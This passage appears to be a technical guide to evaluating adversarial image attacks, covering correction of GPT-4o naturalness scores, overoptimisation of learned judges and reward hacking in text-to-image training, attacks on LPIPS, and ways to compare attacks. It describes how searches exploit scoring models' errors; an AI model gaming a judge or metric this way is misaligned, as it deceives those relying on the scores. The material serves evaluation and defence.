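Each attack's automatic score needs its own correction. On the SCOOTER images, GPT-4o scored SemAdv 0.16 higher than people did and AdvPP 1.02 higher. Subtracting SemAdv's error from AdvPP's score would give +0.34, but people rated AdvPP −0.52. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same correction for different systems in a comparison without a specific justification.

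Some evaluators report the share of images that look modified instead of an average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct yes-or-no verdicts and calculate a confidence interval for the result. The usual correction is

corrected share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

The human-rated sample provides the judge's detection rate and false-positive rate, which are used to correct the share of images it flags. Suppose the judge flags 80% of the images that people call modified and 10% of those they call unmodified. If it flags 45% of all the images, the corrected share is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 50%. This calculation is unstable when the judge is weak. With a detection rate of 30% and the same false-positive rate, the denominator would be only 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the share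 flagged would change the result by five points.

To test how well an automatic score ranks images, it may be better to ask raters to compare images than to score each one. *SeamCam* (2026), a study of how well camouflage hides an object, showed people pairs of images and asked in which one the object was harder to find, because people usually compare more reliably than they score. CamOT, an existing metric, predicted their choices only slightly better than chance. For adversarial images, both pictures in a pair should come from the same attack. Otherwise an automatic judge could predict raters' choices just by recognising which attack made each picture.

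*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) recommends checking both how often the judge agrees with people and whether it changes the conclusions of an evaluation. For an attack, the evaluator can run the equivalence test on the human-rated sample alone and then with the corrected scores. If the two results differ, the write-up should report both.

The evaluation should also report the corrected gap between real and altered images with its confidence interval, the numbers of raters and rated images, and the judge's average error and image-level correlation for each attack. When the judge is updated, the human ratings remain valid for the same images, so the evaluator only has to run the new version and recalculate the correction.

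## What happens when the score is itself optimised

Evaluators usually check a judge against people on images that nobody picked for their scores. An attack with a naturalness term in its objective compares many candidates and keeps the ones the judge rates highest, some of which look natural and some of which the judge has overrated. A judge that agreed well with people before the search can therefore agree poorly with them on the images the search produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this overoptimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

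### How a search finds a score's errors

Suppose a judge's score is the score people would give plus a random error, and each of these varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 1 point. On randomly chosen images, the judge then correlates with people at 0.71. If an attack keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, that image will score about 4.6 points above average. People would put it only about 2.3 points above average, because half of its lead is error. When true quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed, an image with score s has an expected true quality of

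average X + (s − average score) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is 0.5 in this example. It would be 0.8 for a judge whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5.

In this simple model, a longer search exaggerates the score but never makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues found that real searches can do harm. They worked with language models and let a large scoring model stand in for people. Smaller models learned to predict its preferences, and the researchers then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When they kept the best of n answers, it followed

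R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model. The score peaks when d reaches α/2β, and any further search lowers it. Independent, normal errors can't produce such a peak. A likely explanation is that a long search reaches answers unlike those in the training data, where the smaller model's errors are larger.

More training data increases the achievable improvement only slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that this improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K measures how far the search moves from its starting point. Going from 5,000 comparisons to 25 million doubles log M, so the search could safely go about twice as far, but the improvement would be only about 41% larger. The tests used language models,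 so the figures may not carry over to images.

Image metrics have the same weakness. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) adjusted a JPEG-compressed photograph to improve its score on each of 17 metrics. The score improved substantially every time, but many of the resulting images looked worse than the compressed photograph.

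They then chose 11 metrics and used each to train a network for each of four tasks, such as removing blur. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric came first when that same metric scored the results, so a first place of this kind is almost no evidence of quality. When 25 people compared the pictures, nine of the metrics had rank correlations of at most 0.60 with their judgements on every task. LPIPS did best overall, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. Training on several of the metrics that rely on edge strength left ripples around edges.

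Newer learned scores fail in similar ways. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to raise its scores from several scoring models. The generator began to produce pictures with duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. The researchers then tested existing scoring models on 202 pairs of pictures, one flawed and one clean. The best model scored the clean picture higher in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half, and HPS, which predicts human preferences, did so in 53%. Training on HPS and an object detector together only partly reduced the problem, since neither reliably penalised this kind of damage.

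### LPIPS under direct search

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) demonstrated the problem for LPIPS in *E-LPIPS*, a year after LPIPS was published. They made a slightly noisy copy of each of 30 photographs and measured its LPIPS distance from the original. They then searched for an image that stayed within this distance but was as close as possible, in pixel values, to a completely different photograph. The resulting images looked very different from the originals, and their ℓ2 distance from the originals was on average 16.2 times that of the noisy copies.

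LPIPS can also be far too high. Kettunen and colleagues made small pixel changes that raised the LPIPS distance between two nearly identical pictures to 3.1 times the average distance between different photographs. An attack that minimises LPIPS benefits from errors that make the value too low, not from errors like this one.

E-LPIPS, a hardened version of LPIPS, applies the same random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescaling to both images and averages the LPIPS distance over many of these changes. An image that exploits a weakness in one view usually fails in others. E-LPIPS also compares more layers of the network. The same search moved images only 3.0 times as far as the noisy copy, even though it took the random changes into account. Of the individual changes to the metric, the colour changes helped most.

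E-LPIPS matched human choices about as well as ordinary LPIPS (69.2%, against 68.7% and 70.1% for two standard versions). Each evaluation takes about 10% longer, and a precise distance requires averaging at least 300 evaluations, although one per step is generally enough during optimisation.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrained the channel weights of LPIPS on images altered to mislead it. They tested the original and retrained versions on the human choices between two distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. The attack changed each pixel value in one of the two patches by at most 8/255. The table gives each version's percentage agreement with the human choices.

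| Source of the distortion | LPIPS, before | LPIPS, attacked | R-LPIPS, before | R-LPIPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (noise, blur and similar) | 74.6 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 66.3 |
| Neural networks | 83.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 75.2 |
| Enlarging small pictures | 71.4 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 63.3 |
| Removing blur | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.8 | 54.9 |
| Adding colour | 65.5 | 58.7 | 65.6 | 58.0 |
| Creating in-between video frames | 63.0 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 56.6 |
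| Average | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.2 | 62.4 |

Hardening reduced the average loss under attack from 9.9 points to 6.9. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points on average, but by 3.6 points on the traditional distortions. These distortions most resemble the noise in many adversarial images, so the drop would matter most to someone evaluating noise attacks.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) later ran a much harsher test in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They altered the reference picture instead of a distorted one, with a limit of 4/255. The accuracy of R-LPIPS fell from 72.8% to 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The two tests differ too much to compare their figures directly, but resistance to one search evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

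Croce and colleagues also showed that hardening need not reduce accuracy. They retrained CLIP's image network to resist small changes, then tuned it on human similarity choices. One version scored 74.9% on unaltered images and 30.2% under attack, while the same network without hardening scored 71.2% and 0.0%. The hardened network is the better metric, but a search can still usually reverse its choice.

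### UYE and its GPT-4o scores

The evaluation of the UYE vehicle camouflage is partly circular. Its loss contains a network trained to predict GPT-4o's naturalness scores, and Xie and colleagues then used GPT-4o to score the finished pattern. The naturalness term in the loss is

L_per = PE(X) − PE(X′),

where PE(X) is the trained evaluator's average score for the original vehicle images, and PE(X′) is its score for the camouflaged one. Nothing caps this term, so the search still gains from a higher score after the camouflage has overtaken the unpainted vehicle.

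The finished pattern did overtake it. The table compares both with three other patterns. EVPv2 is a network that predicts which object in a picture stands out.

| Vehicle | GPT-4o (higher is better) | Volunteers (higher is better) | DeepGaze (lower is better) | EVPv2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 5.234 | Not rated | 0.244 | 0.580 |
| Background match | 5.598 | Not rated | 0.272 | 0.544 |
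| UPC | 4.950 | 5.833 | 0.336 | 0.574 |
| DAC | 5.104 | 6.133 | 0.340 | 0.593 |
| UYE | 5.855 | 6.016 | 0.360 | 0.571 |

The search may have found patterns that GPT-4o overrates. DeepGaze, which was not part of the loss, predicts that UYE draws 48% more attention than an unpainted car. The sweep of weights also supports this reading. With δ at 0, adding the naturalness term raised the GPT-4o score from 3.784 to 6.317 but moved the DeepGaze value only from 0.395 to 0.393, closing about 1% of the gap to the unpainted car.

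GPT-4o also favours UYE more than people do. Volunteers put DAC slightly ahead of UYE, while GPT-4o put UYE ahead by 0.75. A straight line fitted to the other eight patterns that volunteers rated predicts a GPT-4o score of 5.02 for UYE, based on its human rating. GPT-4o scored it 0.84 higher, a gap larger than UYE's lead over the unpainted car. Eight patterns give only a rough prediction, though, and chance would produce an error at least this large about one time in 12.

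Alternatively, UYE may actually look natural. The volunteers' ratings are the best evidence for this, because the search had no access to them. They gave UYE an average rating of 6.016, the second highest of the nine patterns they rated.

Xie and colleagues made the background-matching pattern without the trained evaluator, and GPT-4o still scored it above the unpainted car, so UYE's higher score doesn't prove overoptimisation. When they printed UYE on paper and photographed it on a toy truck, it scored 6.073, against 4.893 for the bare truck. The high score evidently doesn't depend on fine pixel detail that printing would destroy, but GPT-4o could still be overrating something visible in the pattern.

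Another possible explanation for the DeepGaze result is that a pattern can become more natural while remaining just as eye-catching, as with cars covered in anime artwork. By EVPv2's measure, UYE stood out slightly less than the unpainted car. Attention is still related to naturalness, though. Across the other eight patterns, DeepGaze's scores correlated with the volunteers' ratings about as strongly as GPT-4o's did (−0.68 against 0.70, where the minus sign means that people gave higher ratings to patterns that drew less attention).

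UYE probably does look fairly natural, though GPT-4o's ratings probably overstate how natural. The volunteers didn't rate unpainted cars, so their score can't show whether people find UYE as natural as a car with no camouflage. They also didn't rate a version made without the naturalness term, so UYE's good rating may be due to the background pattern it started from. Both questions would be easy to settle by having volunteers rate the unpainted car and the patterns made with λ at 0 and 0.1, all from the same views.

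### Safeguards

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that changes people do not notice can inflate the scores multimodal judges give. An evaluator therefore needs evidence other than the score that the attack optimises.

A judge kept out of the loss should also play no part in choosing the weights, the prompt or the stopping point, because choosing the best of several settings is a small search. If five settings are equally good and their average scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will beat the average by about 0.06 through luck alone. Hu and colleagues ran a search of this kind when they used GPT-4o scores to choose their blend of SSIM and LPIPS.

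The evaluator should record both the optimised score and the independent judge's score at several points in the search. If the first keeps rising while the second falls, an earlier image is probably the better choice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving far from the starting point worked no better than stopping early.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that language-model judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, a model it descends from or another model in its family. Another OpenAI model would therefore be a weak check on UYE, whose evaluator learned from GPT-4o. A Claude or Gemini model would be better, although the study tested text rather than images. Judges from different families can also make the same mistakes, much as the judges in Hong and colleagues' test often missed the same kind of damage.

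UYE's naturalness term would be less exploitable if it were replaced with max(0, PE(X) − PE(X′)), which stops rewarding higher scores once the painted vehicle scores as well as the unpainted one. Another option is to ask a judge which of two images is better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that training an image generator on such comparisons reduced the over-saturated colours and unnatural darkness it had developed when trained on scores given to each image separately. They partly credit the wider spread of win rates (the share of comparisons each image wins), but their method rescales both scores and win rates to a standard spread, so a likelier cause is that comparisons are more reliable than separate scores.

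**Human checks on the highest-scoring images.** Overrated images collect at the top of the judge's ranking, so a random sample may contain few of them. People should rate a separate set of top-scoring images, mixed with unaltered photographs and randomly chosen altered ones. This set is for finding the judge's errors, and the evaluator should leave it out of the random sample used to correct the judge's average.

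If people find nothing wrong with 30 randomly chosen images from the top group, up to about 10% of that group could still be flawed, at 95% confidence. With 100 images, the limit falls to about 3%. These figures assume the images are independent, which a hundred views of one camouflage pattern are not. The evaluator should therefore also run the search several times and have people rate the highest-scoring pattern from each run.

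## Comparing attacks that differ in both success and appearance

An evaluator with good measures of both success and naturalness may still be unable to say which of two attacks is better. The six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested in SCOOTER are a typical case. The table ranks them by how often they misled the classifier and by how real their images looked to people.

| Attack | Success rate | Rank by success | Rank by human rating |
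|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92% | 1 | 6 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 2 | 4 |
| ACA | 43% | 3 | 3 |
| cAdv | 31% | 4 | 5 |
| SemAdv | 14% | 5 | 2 |
| AdvPP | 8% | 6 | 1 |

One attack is clearly better than another only if it leads on both success and appearance. Only two of the 15 pairs among the six attacks have a clear winner, with ACA and DiffAttack each beating cAdv. The other 13 can't be settled because the study has only one setting of each attack. For example, if NCF were weakened until it succeeded 45% of the time, as DiffAttack does, its images might look better than DiffAttack's or might still look worse.

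### Equal success, equal naturalness or whole curves

An evaluator who has run each attack at several settings can compare naturalness at the same success rate, which shows how conspicuous each attack must be to succeed that often. An evaluator with a fixed standard of appearance would instead compare success rates at the same naturalness. If one attack's trade-off curve lies above the other's everywhere, that attack wins both comparisons. If the curves cross, the winner depends on the chosen level, so the write-up should show both curves in full.

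Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*. They added SSIM to the objective of several existing attacks, with a weight automatically adjusted for each picture. At a 90% success rate, the average SSIM stayed above 0.90 for their versions but fell below 0.75 for the original attacks.

They argue that comparing success rates at the same pixel budget is unfair, because some attacks succeed more often by changing more pixels. Their results for two of the original attacks, DIM and MI-FGSM, support this. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DIM misled the classifier ResNet-101 on 91% of pictures and MI-FGSM on 80%. But DIM's images had an average SSIM of only 0.79, compared with 0.87 for MI-FGSM. Interpolating between DIM's results at 4/255 and 8/255 suggests that, at an SSIM of 0.87, it would succeed on about 77% of pictures,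 slightly fewer than MI-FGSM.

The choice of similarity measure matters just as much. If the evaluator matches the two attacks on LPIPS instead, DIM is ahead again, by about 89% to 80%. The effect is also large when comparing MI-FGSM with its modified version, here against the classifier MobileNet-v2:

| Version of MI-FGSM | Setting | Success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Budget 4/255 | 60.4% | 0.958 | 0.151 |
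| Original | Budget 8/255 | 80.6% | 0.872 | 0.255 |
| With SSIM term | SSIM target 0.96 | 85.4% | 0.958 | 0.276 |
| With SSIM term | SSIM target 0.98 | 80.2% | 0.974 | 0.228 |
| With SSIM term | SSIM target 0.999 | 72.9% | 0.984 | 0.180 |

At an SSIM of 0.958, the modified version's success rate is 25 points higher, but its images are nearly twice as far from the clean images by LPIPS as the original version's are. At an LPIPS of 0.180, the original version would succeed on about 66% of pictures, reducing the gap to 7 points. Most of the 25-point advantage therefore comes from matching the attacks on SSIM, which the modified version optimises. A fair comparison should match them on a measure that neither optimised, preferably human ratings.

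### Judging an attack only by its successes

As in a weight sweep, averaging appearance over successful images can mislead when comparing attacks, because a weak attack may be judged only on its easiest cases. For example, AdvPP may have ranked first for appearance in SCOOTER partly because of which 241 pictures it succeeded on. Having people rate NCF's versions of the same pictures would help show how much this affected the ranking.

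Selection can also bias the comparison against an attack. If the strength of the change varies at random, the attack tends to succeed where the change is strong, so its successful images will look less natural than its failed ones. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the bias favours the weaker attack.

The comparison of capped and uncapped attacks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* shows how much the selection of images can matter. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an attack with an ℓ1 budget can make large changes to a few values unless a cap limits the change to each value. The table gives the cap's effect on three attacks against a ResNet-50, first over all successful images and then over only those where both versions succeeded.

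| Attack | Change in success rate | Change in median LPIPS, all successes | Median change in LPIPS, same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-ℓ1 | −3.9 points | −0.0106 | −0.0105 |
| SLIDE | −2.9 points | −0.0025 | −0.0019 |
| FMN-ℓ1 | −1.4 points | −0.0016 | −0.0012 |

For SLIDE and FMN-ℓ1, the improvement is about a quarter smaller when measured on the same pictures. The selection of pictures may not explain the whole reduction, because the median of a set of differences can differ from the difference between two medians.

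Comparing two attacks only on pictures where both succeed requires enough such pictures. If the attacks succeed on a and b of N pictures, they share at least a + b − N successes. APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 685 of the 766 test pictures without the cap and 655 with it, so the two versions share at least 574. SemAdv and AdvPP succeeded on about 421 and 241 of SCOOTER's 2,966 pictures. If their successes were independent, they would share only about 34.

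For each picture on which the capped attack succeeded, the researchers who tested the cap also reran the uncapped attack, with exactly the total change the capped attack had made as its budget. In the APGD-ℓ1 test on ImageNet, the median of the largest change to any value was 4 brightness levels with the cap and 117 without it. The cap therefore spread the change out instead of merely reducing it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these pictures, but that figure is not comparable with an ordinary success rate, because the test left out every picture on which the capped attack had failed.

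### What six attacks can show

In SCOOTER, the more successful attacks tended to look less real, despite the researchers' conclusion that the two don't correlate. If d is the difference between an attack's two ranks, the squared differences add up to 64, and the rank correlation is

1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 · 64 / 210 = −0.83.

Fazlija and colleagues also write that high success does not align with high imperceptibility, and this claim fits the data better. They note that NCF succeeded but that its images looked worse as a result.

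Six attacks are too few to establish the trend. Of the 720 possible ways to order six attacks, 42 give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so chance would produce one about 6% of the time. Ranking the attacks by the gap between their real and altered images weakens the correlation to −0.71, which chance would match or exceed 14% of the time. The ordinary correlation, calculated from the success rates and ratings rather than their ranks, is −0.72, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.97 to 0.22, which includes both an almost perfect trade-off and no trade-off.

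The result also depends heavily on the two extremes. Without NCF and AdvPP, the rank correlation of the remaining four attacks is −0.40.

Even with 60 attacks, such a correlation wouldn't show how changing one attack's strength affects its appearance. Fazlija and colleagues used settings chosen by the attacks' designers, so each attack contributes only one point from its own curve of success against rating. Suppose attack P can reach 60% success with a rating of −0.5 or 80% with a rating of −0.9, while attack Q can reach 20% with a rating of −1.0 or 40% with a rating of −1.4. Both attacks look worse as they get stronger, but if a study ran each at its weaker setting, the more successful attack would look better.

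### Combined scores

Some evaluators avoid the comparison by combining success and appearance into one number. Xie and colleagues did this for UYE, their vehicle camouflage. They rescaled each measure so that the best entry in the table got 1 and the worst got 0:

scaled score = (worst − value) / (worst − best).

They then weighted detection and human perception equally. Averaging the four detectors' results for the detection half and the three automatic measures of appearance for the perception half reproduces their published scores, so those scores evidently don't include the volunteers' ratings.

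| Vehicle | Detection half | Appearance half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| UYE | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.833 |
| Background match | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.656 |
| DAC | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.589 |
| FCA | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.526 |
| TPA | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.523 |
| Unpainted | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.404 |
| NAP | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.312 |
| LAP | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.268 |

Xie and colleagues made the second-ranked pattern only to match the background, without optimising it to mislead a detector. The unpainted vehicle, which is not an attack, ranks above both NAP and LAP. When attack success and appearance have equal weight, a good appearance can make up for almost complete failure against the detectors.

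Rescaling by the best and worst entries also makes every score depend on which patterns are in the table. FCA is just ahead of TPA, 0.526 to 0.523, but recalculating the scores without UYE puts TPA ahead, 0.537 to 0.533. This is mainly because UYE had the highest GPT-4o score. Removing it narrows the range of GPT-4o scores and raises TPA's scaled score on that measure from 0.32 to 0.37.

UYE's first place depends less on the weights than the background pattern's second place does. UYE leads whenever detection gets more than about 27% of the weight, while the background pattern loses second place to FCA when detection gets about 60%. Reporting these ranges would show readers which rankings depend on the choice of equal weights.

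The same kind of index gives a misleading winner in the toy-truck test. UYE came first with 0.680, and the background pattern fell to last with 0.270, but the bare truck scored higher than UYE on the detection half of the index, 0.43 to 0.36. UYE made the truck easier for YOLOv8 to find, raising its average precision from 0.739 on the bare truck to 0.838, though it lowered GroundingDINO's precision from 0.922 to 0.802. UYE won because it had the highest score from GPT-4o, the model whose ratings had guided its design.

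An evaluator who needs a single number can instead report the share of all attacked images that both fool the victim model and pass as unmodified. An attack's share doesn't change when other attacks are added to or removed from the comparison. Failed attempts stay in the denominator, so an attack that rarely succeeds can't score well just because its few successes look natural.

By a rough calculation from GPT-4o's verdicts on the SCOOTER images, 16.5% of ACA's attacks both mislead the classifier and escape a "modified" rating. The share is 5.7% for AdvPP, 5.1% for DiffAttack, 4.9% for NCF, 3.0% for cAdv and 1.5% for SemAdv. NCF's share is this low even though its success rate against the classifier is 92%. The order could change with human ratings, because GPT-4o too often failed to rate ACA's images, and especially AdvPP's, as modified. Fazlija and colleagues also describe ACA's images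 as only vaguely resembling the originals, so an evaluator would first have to check that they still show the same thing.

### When a model decides what counts as success

A share of this kind depends on the pass mark for naturalness, and sometimes the success rate depends on a pass mark too. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an image-and-text model describe one picture as if it were another. A language model scores how similar the victim model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a success.

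One study tested how much an existing attack improves when it starts from a learned first guess instead of random noise. Two language models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, judged the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions. Their scores correlated at 0.94, but Terra's were 0.116 higher on average.

| Test pictures | Judge | Success, random start | Success, learned start | Gain in success | Gain in average score |
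|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, familiar classes | Qwen | 72.6% | 76.2% | 3.7 points | 0.029 |
| ImageNet, familiar classes | Terra | 82.4% | 85.3% | 2.9 points | 0.028 |
| ObjectNet | Qwen | 53.6% | 59.6% | 5.9 points | 0.033 |
| ObjectNet | Terra | 68.6% | 73.0% | 4.4 points | 0.029 |

Changing the judge raised the success rate of the random start by 10 points on the ImageNet pictures and 15 on ObjectNet, far more than the learned start did. The change of judge also cut the measured gain by about a quarter, but the gain in average score changed much less. Shahgir and colleagues explain that the more lenient judge already counts most pairs as successes, leaving fewer failures to convert.

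The gain depends on how many scores lie just below the 0.50 threshold. Suppose an improvement adds 0.05 to every score. With Qwen as the judge, failures that had scored between 0.45 and 0.50 become successes. If Terra scored every pair 0.116 higher than Qwen, the same improvement would instead convert the pairs that Qwen had scored between 0.334 and 0.384. Unless those two ranges contain equal numbers of pairs, the measured gain will differ between the two judges.

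Raising Terra's threshold to 0.616 would cancel a constant offset, but the real offset probably varies across the scale. Shahgir and colleagues therefore plot the gain at many thresholds for both judges. With Qwen as the judge, the learned start kept its advantage at almost every threshold in their main set-up, so the choice of 0.5 affects the size of the improvement more than its direction.

To compare attacks from different papers, an evaluator should rescore all the descriptions with one judge, because the choice of judge alone may make two published success rates differ by 10 points. The evaluator should fix the success threshold before comparing the attacks, and can have people label a sample of the pairs as successes or failures to help set it.
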